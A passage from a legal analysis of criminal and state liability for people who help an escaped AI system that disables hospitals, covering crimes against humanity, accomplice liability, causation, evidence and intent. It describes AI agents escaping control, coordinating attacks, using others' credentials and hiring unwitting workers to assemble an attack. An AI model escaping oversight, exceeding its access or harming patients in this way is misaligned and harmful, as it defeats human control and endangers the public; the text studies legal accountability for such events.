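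The Ongwen judges adopted a similar test in 2021, asking whether a group had "sufficient resources, means and capacity" to bring about the attack. Many of the groups in the court's cases would pass even Kaul's test. ICC judges in the case of Bosco Ntaganda, another Congolese commander, described a militia with an established hierarchy, a headquarters in the town of Bunia, and a policy of attacking non-Hema civilians and driving them out of Ituri province.

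A national court might avoid the policy requirement by applying customary law. In 2002 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that custom required no policy, and Wilmshurst and colleagues regard the requirement as less clear in customary law than under the Rome Statute. According to *The Draft Convention on Crimes Against Humanity* (2014), the policy requirement is the part of Article 7 that critics most often want rewritten. The UN's International Law Commission nevertheless kept it in its 2015 draft of a separate convention. Even without the policy requirement, a prosecutor in the example case would have to show an attack directed against civilians.

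### Helpers or AI agents as an organisation

| Test | The engineer and the sympathiser | A group of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya majority (2010): capable of acts that infringe basic human values | Doubtful, since they have no hierarchy and only the system has the means | Capable, if a court can treat software as a group |
| Kaul (2010): a lasting, state-like body of people | No | No, because the members must be people |
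| *Katanga* and *Ongwen* (2014, 2021): the means and coordination to bring about an attack | No, since they have not organised themselves to attack anyone | Means and coordination possible, but every precedent concerns people |

A larger ring of helpers might come closer to meeting the test. If thirty sympathisers ran copies in ten countries, pooled their money and moved the weights whenever the police got near, they would have the kind of coordination that the *Katanga* judges looked for. Under the prosecutor's draft, hacker groups and corporations can qualify as organisations in appropriate cases. But Article 7 requires a policy to attack civilians, and the ring's policy would be to keep the system running. The ring would meet that requirement if its members agreed to let the system cripple hospitals to deter raids.

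AI agents could conceivably be the organisation themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had coordinated on their own message board. The rule that only human beings can commit crimes does not rule this out, because the organisation is not the defendant. The ICC cannot try a state or a corporation either, but the policy of either can turn a person's murders into crimes against humanity.

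There are still good reasons to expect the argument to fail. Both Kaul and the *Katanga* majority described an organisation as a group of persons, and no international court has found one without human members. A policy to attack civilians also implies that somebody chose to target them, and judges would have to find an equivalent decision in a model's records. Article 22's rule on ambiguity would favour the accused, since it is far from clear that "organisation" includes software. Even a court that accepted the argument would have established only the context of the crime, and would still have to find that a human being committed or assisted a murder within it.

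### Knowledge of the attack

The accused must know of the attack, but need not know all its characteristics or the details of the policy behind it. If the attack is only beginning, intent to further it is enough under the Elements of Crimes.

The engineer copied the weights and started the system weeks before it entered any hospital, and did not intend to further an attack. If the sympathiser kept paying for the servers after reading that patients were dying, they would know the facts, which could be enough for this part of the definition. But that knowledge would not make the deaths part of anyone's policy, and the prosecutor would separately have to prove the intent that murder requires.

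### Strict construction and the creation of risk

Judges can apply an old definition to a new weapon without breaching Article 22. The prosecutor's draft cites Mohamed Shahabuddeen, a judge at the Yugoslavia tribunal, who asked whether existing law could reasonably cover the circumstances, even if no one had applied it to them before. Murder by computer easily meets that test because the definition of murder has never depended on the weapon. Treating a group of AI agents as an organisation would be a larger step because it would change who can be behind an attack. *Introduction to the Symposium* (Urs, 2025) reports that lawyers who commented on the draft were already worried about prosecutors widening the crimes by analogy.

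Strict construction also prevents judges from adding an offence of creating a catastrophic risk. Article 7 does not list exposing a population to a danger that never materialises. The Rome Statute does punish attempts, but a person who attempts murder has to intend it. It also punishes direct and public incitement to genocide even if no genocide follows, but only if the speaker has genocidal intent. National legislators have gone further, as the British Parliament did when it extended section 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act to acts that only create a risk.

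The result is hard to defend as a ranking of dangers. A helper who knowingly took a one-in-ten chance of killing a million people would have committed no crime against humanity if no one died, while a militia leader who had a hundred villagers killed might well have committed one.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), a paper about legal rights for AI systems, states that human extinction by AI "would likely qualify as a crime against humanity". Extinction would certainly be widespread, but under Article 7 it would also have to follow from a state's or an organisation's policy to attack civilians. An extinction that nobody wanted would not meet that requirement.

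### The gravity test

A case that satisfied every part of Article 7 could still be too minor for the ICC. Article 17 requires the court to reject cases that are not grave enough, which the judges assess by the scale, nature, manner and impact of the crimes. In 2010 ten people died after Israeli soldiers boarded a flotilla bound for Gaza. The prosecutor declined to investigate because she considered the case insufficiently grave, and she kept to that decision even though judges repeatedly told her to reconsider.

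Gravity depends on more than the number of deaths. In 2016 the court convicted Ahmad al-Mahdi of a war crime for destroying shrines in Timbuktu, although the charge involved no deaths. Prosecutors also consider the suspect's degree of responsibility, and the draft policy includes the wider effects of an attack on critical services and infrastructure. The mass-death variant would be grave enough on scale alone, but the original version, with only some injured patients and a few days' disruption, probably would not.

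Pircher (2025), in *The OTP's Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes*, notes that cyber harm is difficult to measure. After a hospital system fails, investigators would have to separate the patients who died because of the failure from those who would have died anyway. The prosecutor also compares each possible case with the others awaiting investigation, many of which concern wartime killings with much clearer causes of death.

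### The prosecutor's policy on cyber-enabled crimes

The ICC prosecutor's office issued the final version of its policy on cyber-enabled crimes on 3 December 2025. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) called it the first major policy response by an international prosecuting authority to how new technologies affect its work. The policy creates no crimes. Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes* explains that ordinary hacking and fraud remain matters for national courts unless they form part of, or facilitate, a crime in the Rome Statute. On that basis, the engineer's copying would stay with national prosecutors.

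According to The Filipino Times' *ICC launches new policy to prosecute cyber-enabled international crimes*, the ICC prosecutor's office promised to treat cyber-enabled crimes "on an equal basis with other types of criminality" and to pursue facilitators as well as perpetrators. Its examples include attacks on essential services that kill or seriously injure civilians, if they are connected to an armed conflict or to a widespread or systematic attack. People who help an AI system evade control would count as facilitators only if they assisted a crime within the court's jurisdiction. In CircleID's *ICC Cyber-Enabled Crimes and DNS Abuse*, the law professor Joanna Kulesza likewise reads the policy as covering cyber operations that are part of broader campaigns of violence, persecution or war.

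The office takes a fairly broad view of where a cyber-enabled crime happens. Its March 2025 draft describes a person in one state who deliberately attacks a hospital in another during an armed conflict, killing or injuring patients. The ICC would have jurisdiction if either state had joined the Rome Statute. The office also thinks the court can try an accomplice who acted outside any member state, as long as the crime took place inside one. If the hospital's state were a member, the sympathiser's location would therefore not prevent the court from having jurisdiction, although there would still have to be a crime that the court can try.

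The draft covers AI in one paragraph, which describes a spectrum from AI that people use as a mere tool to a future system with sentience or even personhood. In between are autonomous tools whose effects their designers and users neither intended nor foresaw, which comes close to the example case. The office wrote only that such cases would follow the same principles as any other, including the need for a guilty mind. A working group whose comments the ICC's bar association (ICCBA) published found this insufficient for semi-autonomous or opaque systems, and asked the office to explain how the rules on accomplices and commanders would apply. According to ASIL, the final policy recognises a need to understand how autonomous AI systems affect responsibility.

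No court has yet tested the office's views. Digital Watch knew of no public ICC case centred on cyber-enabled crimes, though Reuters reported in 2024 that prosecutors were investigating cyberattacks in Ukraine as possible war crimes.

### Genocide, war crimes and aggression

Genocide requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, because of what it is. The patients in the example died because they were in hospital when the network failed. Even in the mass-death variant, neither helper wanted to destroy any group, and a large number of deaths cannot substitute for that intent.

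A war crime has to take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it, and the example has no armed conflict. Even if the hospital state were at war, the prosecutor would have to connect the system's behaviour to the fighting. Many war crimes also require an "attack" in the military sense, and Chatham House's paper leaves open whether an AI system can carry out an attack if it starts causing harm on its own, without any human having decided on violence.

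The crime of aggression covers only people who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action, and it requires one state to use armed force against another. If a government took over the escaped system and used it to disable a rival state's hospitals, the government's leaders might face that charge. The engineer and the sympathiser would not, because they are private citizens with no power over any state's forces.

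## Whose act it is when an AI system causes the harm

Criminal lawyers distinguish the principal, who commits a crime, from the accessory, who helps or encourages someone else to commit it. The engineer and the sympathiser in the example case look like accessories to the attack on the hospitals, because they supplied the means but did not carry it out. But a person can be an accessory only if someone else commits a crime, and international law does not treat an AI system as a person who can commit one. If the system chose the hospitals by itself, there may be no crime to which the engineer and the sympathiser could be accessories.

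*Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) distinguishes crimes that people commit with AI from harm that an AI system does on its own. A person who uses a system to commit a crime is responsible for it in the ordinary way. If the system acts autonomously and unpredictably, the result may be what the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch call a "hard AI crime", which nobody can trace to a person's wrongful act.

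### The routes in Article 25

Article 25 of the Rome Statute sets out the ways a person can be responsible for a crime. It applies very differently depending on whether a human aimed the system at the hospitals.

| Route | What the prosecutor must show | If a person aimed the system at the hospitals | If the system chose the hospitals itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing the crime directly | The accused carried it out, with any tool | That person is the principal | Neither helper carried out the attack |
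| Committing it through another person | The accused controlled whoever carried it out | Disputed, because the system is not a person | Neither helper controlled the choice |
| Committing it jointly | A shared plan virtually certain to lead to the crime, and an essential contribution | Possible for everyone who shared the plan | The plan was only to keep the system running |
| Ordering or instigating | The accused prompted another person to commit it | Possible for anyone who urged that person on | There was no person to prompt |
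| Assisting | The accused helped another person's crime | Possible for both helpers, depending on their purpose | There was no crime to assist |
| Contributing to a group's crime | A group of persons acted with a common purpose | Possible if that person belonged to such a group | No group of persons was behind the attack |

A person can commit a crime directly without picking every target. Coco gives the example of a cyberwarfare specialist who corrupts an enemy's training data so that its targeting system mistakes hospitals and shelters for military sites. The enemy's forces deploy the system without knowing this, and it strikes civilians as the specialist intended. Coco regards the specialist as the principal, who used the weapon much as a gunman uses a trigger. An engineer who retrained the stolen model to attack hospitals would be in a similar position, but the engineer in the example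 case only copied the model and switched it on.

Coco also allows for guilt by omission, where someone has a legal duty to stop a system, realises that it is doing unlawful harm and deliberately leaves it running. The sympathiser holds the administrator passwords and so could stop the system, but may not have a legal duty to. The Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions, but some national courts impose a duty on people who create a danger. In 1983 the House of Lords upheld the arson conviction of a squatter who had fallen asleep with a lit cigarette, woken to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. An English prosecutor could argue that the sympathiser did much the same by leaving the servers on, though only for patients who died after the sympathiser learned of the attack.

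Several scholars would rely instead on the rule about committing a crime "through another person", treating the AI system as that person. The rule covers someone who acts through an innocent agent, such as a courier who does not know that the parcel contains a bomb, and it applies "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". Coco objects that an AI system is not a person, so its user is simply a direct perpetrator. The user is a principal on either view, but neither label fits the sympathiser. Wilmshurst and colleagues describe the indirect perpetrator as controlling another's will and acts, whereas the sympathiser could switch the system off but did not decide what it did.

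The two helpers acted together, and each made a contribution that the scheme needed. ICC judges require both for joint commission, but they also require a common plan that is virtually certain to result in the crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal used a looser doctrine called joint criminal enterprise. In its extended form, a member of a criminal plan is also guilty of crimes outside the plan that were its natural and foreseeable consequence. Some scholars hope to use this form for harm that an AI system adds to a human scheme. ICC judges have avoided the doctrine, and judges at Cambodia's war-crimes tribunal found in 2010 that customary law did not support the extended form. Coco mainly objects that the extended form still requires somebody to commit the additional crime, which a machine cannot do.

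Instigation means prompting another human being, so a person who tells an AI system to attack a hospital is a direct perpetrator, not an instigator. An AI system can also encourage a human to commit a crime. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, meaning to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after a chatbot had told him that his purpose was "very wise". Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, thinks a human who had encouraged Chail in this way would probably have been guilty as an accessory. A court gave Chail a nine-year custodial sentence, which began in a secure psychiatric hospital, but there was no human instigator to charge.

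Assistance is the most natural description of what both helpers did, and international tribunals have interpreted it broadly. Help counts if it has a substantial effect on the crime, even if it was given long before, from far away and without any agreement with the principal. Help given after the crime can also count if the principal was relying on it. But Coco concludes that if a fully autonomous system carried out all of the conduct, there was no crime for anyone to assist.

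The result changes when humans use the system's output. Coco gives the example of an intelligence officer who oversees a biased surveillance tool, which the government later uses to round up members of an ethnic group. The officer may be an accessory because the people making the arrests are human principals. Similarly, if a criminal gang took over the escaped model and used it to attack the hospitals, the sympathiser's payments could count as assisting the gang, depending on what the sympathiser knew and wanted.

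The provision on group crimes covers outsiders who contribute to a group's plans, such as a supplier who maintains an AI system for a client known to intend crimes. But it refers to "a group of persons", and Coco doubts it can apply to an autonomous system without coordinated human direction. AI agents sharing a message board, as in July 2026, would not qualify as such a group.

Outside Article 25, commanders and other superiors are liable under the Rome Statute if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. This rule could apply to a chief executive whose staff deliberately used an AI system to commit atrocities. It would not make the sympathiser liable for what the system does, because a subordinate, too, must be someone who can commit a crime.

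### Proposals to hold the AI system liable

Swart (2023), in *Constructing “Electronic Liability” for International Crimes*, proposes making the AI system itself liable, because investigators often cannot identify the people behind a system and even its programmers may be unable to predict what it will do. Legal personality is not limited to human beings. Companies have it, New Zealand has extended it to land and rivers, and in 2015 a judge in Argentina granted it to an orangutan. In 2017 the European Parliament recommended considering a similar status for the most advanced robots.

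Swart would amend Articles 1 and 25 of the Rome Statute to include legal persons and apply strict liability, so a court would need to find only that the accused caused the harm. Penalties could include fines and guarantees against repeating the conduct. The humans involved could still be tried. Swart accepts that this would be a very large change. Even national courts resist strict liability for serious crimes, and ICC judges said in 2009 that the Rome Statute does not endorse it.

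Abbott and Sarch were more cautious in a 2019 article. They argued that a coherent theory of punishing AI is possible, partly by analogy with punishing companies, but that punishing AI would not be worth the drawbacks and legal upheaval. They preferred modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, along with wider civil liability.

Coco rejects punishing AI systems because they cannot form a guilty mind, feel guilt or suffer the consequences, and most scholars agree that responsibility should stay with the humans. Krook raises a more practical objection. If a court punished one running copy of a model, a user could start another, and punishing the whole model would also penalise copies that had done nothing. In the example case, if anyone paid a fine, it would be the sympathiser. The useful step would be to seize the servers and delete the weights, which police with a warrant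 could do without convicting the software.

Swart's proposal would nevertheless affect helpers, because if an AI system could commit a crime, the engineer and the sympathiser could be accessories to it. A legislature could achieve much the same result with less upheaval by making the helper's own conduct an offence.

### People who do not know what they are part of

An escaped AI system may also get help from people who don't know they are helping it. Krook describes how an AI agent with access to a payment card can hire workers through ordinary freelance websites. In February 2026, RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can advertise physical tasks, carried a request for somebody to meet a man outside a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. Krook thinks an agent could divide a terrorist attack into equally innocent tasks. One person would buy fertiliser, another would buy a backpack, a third would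 rent storage space, and a fourth would buy tickets to a sporting event. Each task is lawful, and nobody who did only one would see the plan.

English law has dealt with unwitting participants for centuries. In the sixteenth-century case of Saunders and Archer, a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The wife was innocent because she knew nothing of the poison, and the husband was guilty of murder although he had not handed the child the apple. The judges decided that Archer, who had helped the husband plan his wife's death, was not an accessory to the child's murder, because he had agreed only to the killing of the wife. A sympathiser who had agreed only to keep a model running could make a stronger version of that argument.

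When a crime is committed through an innocent agent, responsibility normally falls on the person who set the plan in motion. If an AI system made the plan without human direction, there may be no such person. Krook examined five scenarios, each with a user, an AI agent, a developer and a hired worker. Of these 20 parties, Krook found only one clearly liable, a user who had told the agent to commit the crime. Krook judged that ten others could be liable depending on their knowledge, intent or negligence, and that nine would not be. Five of those nine are the AI agent itself, so the count makes the gap in liability look larger than it is.

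A recruit who works out what is happening and carries on is no longer innocent, and deliberately avoiding the truth may count as knowledge. Such a recruit would also be the missing principal. If the system paid a hospital cleaner to plug a device into the network, and the cleaner knew that patients would die, the cleaner could be guilty of murder under national law. The prosecutor could then ask whether the sympathiser had assisted the cleaner's crime.

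Krook warns that when the user is anonymous, the police will have a strong incentive to find a way to hold the worker responsible, because the worker is the only person they can identify. In the example case, the worker could be a freelancer who rented the servers for what looked like an ordinary software company.

### The chain between helper and harm

To convict either helper of killing the patients, a prosecutor must also show causation, which usually has two parts. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, explains them in an article on state responsibility. Factual causation means that the harm would not have happened without the conduct. Legal causation means that the link between the conduct and the harm is direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding someone responsible. National criminal courts draw a similar distinction.

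The engineer's copying probably passes the factual test, because without it the developer could have switched off the only copy. The sympathiser's payments pass if the servers would otherwise have shut down, but may fail if other supporters were ready to pay. If a dozen people were running copies in a dozen countries, each could argue that the attack would have happened anyway. An assistance charge would avoid this difficulty because it requires only a substantial effect on the crime, while joint commission requires a contribution without which the plan would have failed.

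Many people besides the helpers may have contributed to the harm to the patients. The developer trained the model and failed to protect it, a data-centre company supplied the electricity, and the hospitals may have been running old software. Coco calls this the "problem of many hands", and adds a "problem of many things", because vast and varied training data also shape what a model does. These problems make it harder to decide whom to blame, but criminal courts do not look for a single cause, and a burglar can be convicted even if the window had a weak lock.

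The defence would do better to argue that the system's own decision broke the chain of causation. English courts accept that another adult's free, deliberate and informed act can break it. In 2007 the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, because the user had freely chosen to inject it and so caused his own death.

Another person's free and informed choice to cause a harm can relieve an earlier actor of responsibility for it. A court that regards an AI system as a thing would have trouble extending that rule to it. A fire that spreads in an unexpected direction has made no such choice, so it does not relieve the person who lit it. Treating AI systems as things therefore makes it harder for the prosecutor to prove assistance but easier to prove causation. The defence could reply that a system that plans and selects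 targets is nothing like a fire. No international court has decided the point.

Foreseeability would then matter more than the system's autonomy. Marques argues that a state that deploys an AI system without adequate testing or supervision should be responsible for predictable harm, and that only highly sophisticated or unprecedented interference by an outsider might break the chain of causation. If criminal courts took a similar view, the helpers would struggle to call a break-in unforeseeable after July 2026. They could still argue that nobody would have expected the system to disable a hospital.

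### From an account to a named person

The ICC and many national courts can convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. Intelligence agencies and security companies often publicly blame a particular government or gang for a cyberattack, but they seldom identify an individual.

Wilmshurst and colleagues divide the investigation into three steps. Investigators first find the network or device that carried out the operation, usually with the help of software engineers who can read its logs. They then establish who was responsible. Finally, they connect a particular person to the activity, because owning the device is not enough. In the example case, the defence could answer each obvious piece of evidence.

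| Evidence | What it could show | What the defence could say |
|---|---|---|
| The company's record of the download | The engineer's account copied the weights at a certain time | A colleague or an intruder used the account |
| Payments for the servers | The sympathiser's card or bank account paid | Someone stole the card, or the payer thought the servers were for something else |
| A copy of the weights on a seized laptop | The laptop held the model | Somebody else put the file there, or the AI system did |
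| A login with the administrator password | A certain device had control of the servers | Another person was using the device |

Prosecutors can close these gaps by combining different kinds of evidence. Wilmshurst and colleagues mention browser histories, intercepted messages and the technical characteristics that identify a device. The sympathiser would find it hard to explain away an email in which they refused the company's demand for a shutdown if it was sent from the phone that had logged in to the servers.

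Defendants in AI cases can raise an unusual defence, that the system itself committed the act. A jury could not dismiss the suggestion that an escaped model had opened an account or moved a file itself, because OpenAI's models obtained other people's credentials and used accounts on several services in July 2026. Krook points out that without records of a user's instructions, nobody can tell whether an AI agent obeyed an order or departed from it. In the example case, those records are on servers that the sympathiser controls and could wipe. If several copies of the model were running, investigators would also have to show which one had attacked the hospitals.

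Much of the other evidence belongs to private companies, often in another country. States usually request it under mutual legal assistance treaties, and these requests can take months or years. American law restricts what US companies may give directly to foreign governments, especially the contents of messages. The Cloud Act of 2018 allows exceptions by agreement, but by January 2026 only Britain and Australia had one. European Union rules that apply from August 2026 let authorities in one member state order a provider in another to hand over data within ten days, and to preserve data for 60 days in the meantime.

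Some police forces might be tempted to break into the foreign servers themselves. Some states consider this a breach of international law, and a court might exclude what the police found. Even if the evidence were admissible, a government might withhold it to avoid revealing how its agencies got in.

The ICC prosecutor cannot issue subpoenas or search warrants and depends on states and companies for help. The United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor and several judges in 2025, and Wilmshurst and colleagues expect these to make American technology companies cautious about cooperating. The court's rules on admitting digital evidence are flexible. Its 2017 arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, relied partly on social media posts showing executions. But convincing fakes are now easy to make, so prosecutors look for witnesses or other records to support a video or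 a log file.

Investigators from different countries have handled comparable cases together. Australia, Belgium, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Ukraine jointly investigated the shooting down of flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, and a Dutch court later convicted three of the four suspects. When the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with hacking Ukrainian government networks, the FBI worked with 12 partners from nine governments. Few states could investigate the attack on the hospitals without help, and a poor country whose hospitals had failed might be among the least able.

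### When a state answers for the theft or the harm

A state cannot stand trial at the ICC, but it can be required to end its wrongful conduct, apologize to another state or compensate it. The UN's International Law Commission set out the main rules on state responsibility in 2001. A state is responsible for what its soldiers, spies and officials do, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as Marques notes. If an intelligence officer had copied the weights while on duty, the theft would be the state's act.

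The engineer is a private person, and a state is responsible for what a private person does on its instructions or under its direction or control. Money and encouragement are not necessarily enough. In 1986 the ICJ held that financing, training and equipping the contra rebels in Nicaragua did not by itself make the United States responsible for their abuses. To be responsible, the United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which the abuses happened. A government would probably meet that test if it told the engineer which files to take and where to send them, but probably not if it only let it be known that it would pay well for the model.

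A state can also become responsible for private people's acts by adopting them afterwards. In 1980 the ICJ held Iran responsible for the students' occupation of the US embassy in Tehran because Iran's leaders had approved the occupation and decided to maintain it. If the sympathiser's government publicly endorsed the hosting and ordered it to continue, it would be in a similar position.

The injured state must also show that the conduct broke an international obligation. States disagree about whether spying on foreign companies breaks one, so a government could direct the theft of model weights and still deny having broken international law. Disabling another country's hospitals is a much clearer violation. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that international law forbids states to use AI agents to cause physical harm abroad, but that an agent's acts are not directly attributable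 to a state. The state whose hospitals were disabled would therefore have to trace the attack to the actions of officials or people under their direction. Marques would hold a state that deployed the system responsible for reasonably foreseeable consequences, but *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that an agent's behaviour may be too unpredictable to count as foreseeable.

In the example case as it stands, no government was involved, and the hospital state would have to rely on a duty of due diligence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible after mines in its waters had damaged two British warships. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn approaching ships, but it did not find that Albania had laid them. It said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

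According to Just Security, states "arguably" have a similar duty over AI agents that private developers and users build or run on their territory. The duty would cover both malfunctions and misuse, and harm to foreign governments, companies and individuals. It is only arguable because states disagree on how far due diligence binds them in cyberspace, and the UN's list of expected conduct there is voluntary.

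Even on a broad view of the duty, a state only has to take reasonable steps, not guarantee the result. The server state would have done nothing wrong while it had no reason to suspect what the rented machines were running. That would change if the hospital state sent it evidence of the attack and the address of the data centre, and the server state's police did nothing despite having the legal power to cut the electricity.

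## What the helper must have known or intended

If a prosecutor can link the engineer or the sympathiser to the deaths in the mass-death variant, the prosecutor must then prove what that person was thinking. Neither wanted anyone to die, but criminal law often punishes people for results they did not want, depending on how likely they thought those results were.

### Four states of mind

Criminal lawyers commonly distinguish four states of mind, ranked here from most to least blameworthy.

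| State of mind | Meaning | How the sympathiser might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person acts in order to bring about the result | Pays for the servers so that the system will kill patients |
| Knowledge | The person may not want the result but is aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events | Has watched every attack kill patients, knows another is starting, and pays anyway |
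| Recklessness | The person sees a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead | Has read a warning that the system might attack hospitals, and pays anyway |
| Negligence | The person misses a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Never checks what the system is doing |

Motive is separate from purpose. Someone who poisons a relative for the inheritance and someone who does it out of pity both have the purpose of killing.

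Lawyers in continental Europe also use the term *dolus eventualis* for the state of mind of a person who foresees a possible result and accepts it. Judges at the ICC have treated it as broadly equivalent to recklessness, but at first they disagreed about whether it was enough for a conviction.

### Article 30 and the taking of risks

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. For a consequence such as a death, a person has intent if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The engineer meant to copy the weights, but a murder charge also requires one of these two states of mind about the deaths.

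The first judges to interpret the article read it broadly. According to *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute* (Badar, 2009), they ruled in January 2007 that it included *dolus eventualis*, in the case against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader accused of using child soldiers. In September 2008 the same chamber avoided relying on the concept in the case against Germain Katanga.

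Another chamber rejected it in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, whose troops had killed, raped and looted in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. Prosecutors argued that Bemba had sent them there knowing how they had behaved on earlier missions. In the International Criminal Court's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009), the judges held that "will occur" means virtual certainty, meaning that the result will follow unless something unexpected prevents it. They reasoned that the drafters could have written "may occur" if they had wanted to include mere risk. The judges found that Bemba had not met the standard and sent him to trial only as a commander. They did so on the ground that he knew his troops were committing crimes or were about to, and had not taken all reasonable measures to prevent or repress them.

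Lubanga's trial judges also excluded *dolus eventualis* in 2012, though they described foreseeing a consequence in terms of risk and probability. In December 2014, the appeals judges upheld his conviction and adopted virtual certainty as the standard for foreseeing a consequence.

Other courts have required less for some crimes. Coco notes that the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians, but the example case involves no war. For killings charged at the ICC, the Case Matrix Network, an online reference work for war-crimes lawyers, concludes that Article 30 excludes recklessness and gross negligence.

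An AI system's unpredictability makes virtual certainty even harder to prove. Coco describes a disagreement over how much users must understand. One view is that users should know in some depth how a system works, and another is that courts should ask only what effects users expected in the particular setting. The second approach is more realistic for the sympathiser, who could not work out the system's plans from its weights but could see from a server log that it had already disabled six hospitals.

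### Purpose and knowledge in assisting a crime

Assistance requires a human principal, so suppose a criminal gang took over the escaped model and used it to kill patients as part of a crime against humanity, while the sympathiser kept paying for the servers.

Under Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, the helper must have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. In 2016, in a case about bribing witnesses at Bemba's trial, ICC judges held that this wording requires more than knowing one's conduct will help. Verfassungsblog's *Setting It in Stone* (2026) takes this to mean that an accomplice must desire the criminal outcome. On Coco's less strict reading, the accomplice must intend to assist the crime but need not share every part of the main offender's intent. An accomplice to genocide, for example, would have to know that the killers intend to destroy a group but would not have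 to share that intent.

Purpose is also the usual test for accomplices in American federal law, and courts infer it from what the accused did. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* compares two cases. Staff at Backpage, a website that carried prostitution advertisements, rewrote the advertisements to hide what they offered and coached customers on evading the site's own checks. Two officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others. FedEx shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies on the same terms as any other parcel, and prosecutors dropped their case against it four days into the trial. A data-centre company that rented machines to the gang on ordinary terms would resemble FedEx, while a sympathiser who disguised the system's traffic each time a hospital traced it would be closer to Backpage.

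The Rome Statute accepts knowledge in one situation, where a person who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose can be guilty if they know that the group intends to commit it. ICC judges convicted Katanga on this basis in 2014. This rule would suit the case against a sympathiser who knew the gang's plans but disliked them.

Earlier tribunals generally treated knowledge as enough for all forms of assistance, although some trial chambers wavered. In February 2013, appeals judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the former chief of staff of the Yugoslav army, who had sent weapons and officers to Bosnian Serb forces. They required proof that he had "specifically directed" the aid towards crimes, and not towards the war effort in general. The judges treated this as a rule about conduct, but in practice it meant that knowledge was not enough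 to convict someone who supplied an army from a distance.

The specific direction requirement did not last. In September 2013 the appeals chamber of the Special Court for Sierra Leone upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, Liberia's former president, who had armed and advised rebels in Sierra Leone. The chamber held that customary law required neither specific direction nor purpose, and that helpers could be guilty if they were aware of a substantial likelihood that they were assisting a crime. In January 2014 the Yugoslavia tribunal's own appeals chamber rejected the requirement it had adopted in *Perišić*, in a case against Nikola Šainović, a former Yugoslav deputy prime minister, and others.

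A national court that can apply customary law might therefore convict the sympathiser for conduct that the ICC could not punish as assistance. But even customary law requires the helper to be aware of a substantial likelihood of assisting a crime, which is more than being aware that something might go wrong. A person who thinks a crime unlikely does not meet that standard.

### Lafarge and the Islamic State

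The clearest recent statement of the knowledge standard comes from a French case about a cement plant that the French company Lafarge opened in northern Syria in 2010. Lafarge moved its foreign managers to Egypt in 2012 because of the civil war, but its Syrian employees kept working. To keep the plant open, its subsidiary paid the armed groups that controlled the area, including the Islamic State. The Court of Cassation's *Decision* (2021) refers to $15.6 million paid to an intermediary and to suppliers linked to the Islamic State. Weill's *Lafarge trial* (2026) puts the payments to the Islamic State and other groups at about $10 million.

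In 2019 a Paris appeals court threw out a charge against Lafarge of complicity in crimes against humanity, because the company's payments were meant to keep a factory running and showed no wish to be associated with atrocities. France's highest court reversed that ruling in September 2021. It held that it is enough for accomplices to know that the perpetrators are committing or will commit a crime against humanity, and that their help makes it easier. They do not have to belong to the criminal organisation, support its plan or approve of its crimes. The judges regarded Lafarge's commercial aim as motive, not intent. They feared that a stricter rule would let many accomplices go unpunished, even though such crimes depend on their combined acts.

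Lafarge challenged the charge again after the Paris court restored it in May 2022. The Court of Cassation upheld the charge in January 2024, according to JURIST's *France top court upholds charges of crimes against humanity against manufacturing company* (2024). But these rulings decided only whether there was enough evidence to keep investigating. Peters & Peters' *Lafarge charged with complicity in crimes against humanity* describes that investigation as still under way, so no court has yet found Lafarge guilty of complicity.

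The terrorism charges moved faster. On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted Lafarge and eight people of financing terrorism. It sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison and fined the company €1.125 million, as Schumacher (2026) reported in *France*. All of them have appealed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria* (2026). In the United States, Lafarge had already pleaded guilty in 2022 to supporting a terrorist organisation and agreed to pay about $780 million.

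A French prosecutor could use the Court of Cassation's 2021 Lafarge ruling against a sympathiser who kept paying after the gang's killings were in the news. It would not matter that the sympathiser only wanted to keep the model running. The ruling would be much less useful for payments made before anyone had planned an attack. The court also emphasised that Lafarge had paid an organisation whose purpose was purely criminal, which is hard to claim of a general-purpose AI model.

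### Six motives

People could help an AI system escape for different reasons. In each row of the table below, the helper has copied the model and kept it running, and several thousand patients have died. The table considers only the mental element. A charge that meets this element could still fail because no human committed the main crime, or because nobody had a policy of attacking civilians.

| Motive | Purpose | Knowledge that deaths will follow | Recklessness |
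|---|---|---|---|
| Money | No, unless the payment was for helping an attack | Only if the helper knew of a planned or continuing attack | Yes, if the helper saw a serious risk |
| Service to a state | Only if the helper meant to assist the state's attack | Yes, if the helper knew that the state was going to attack | Likely if the helper knew the state wanted a weapon |
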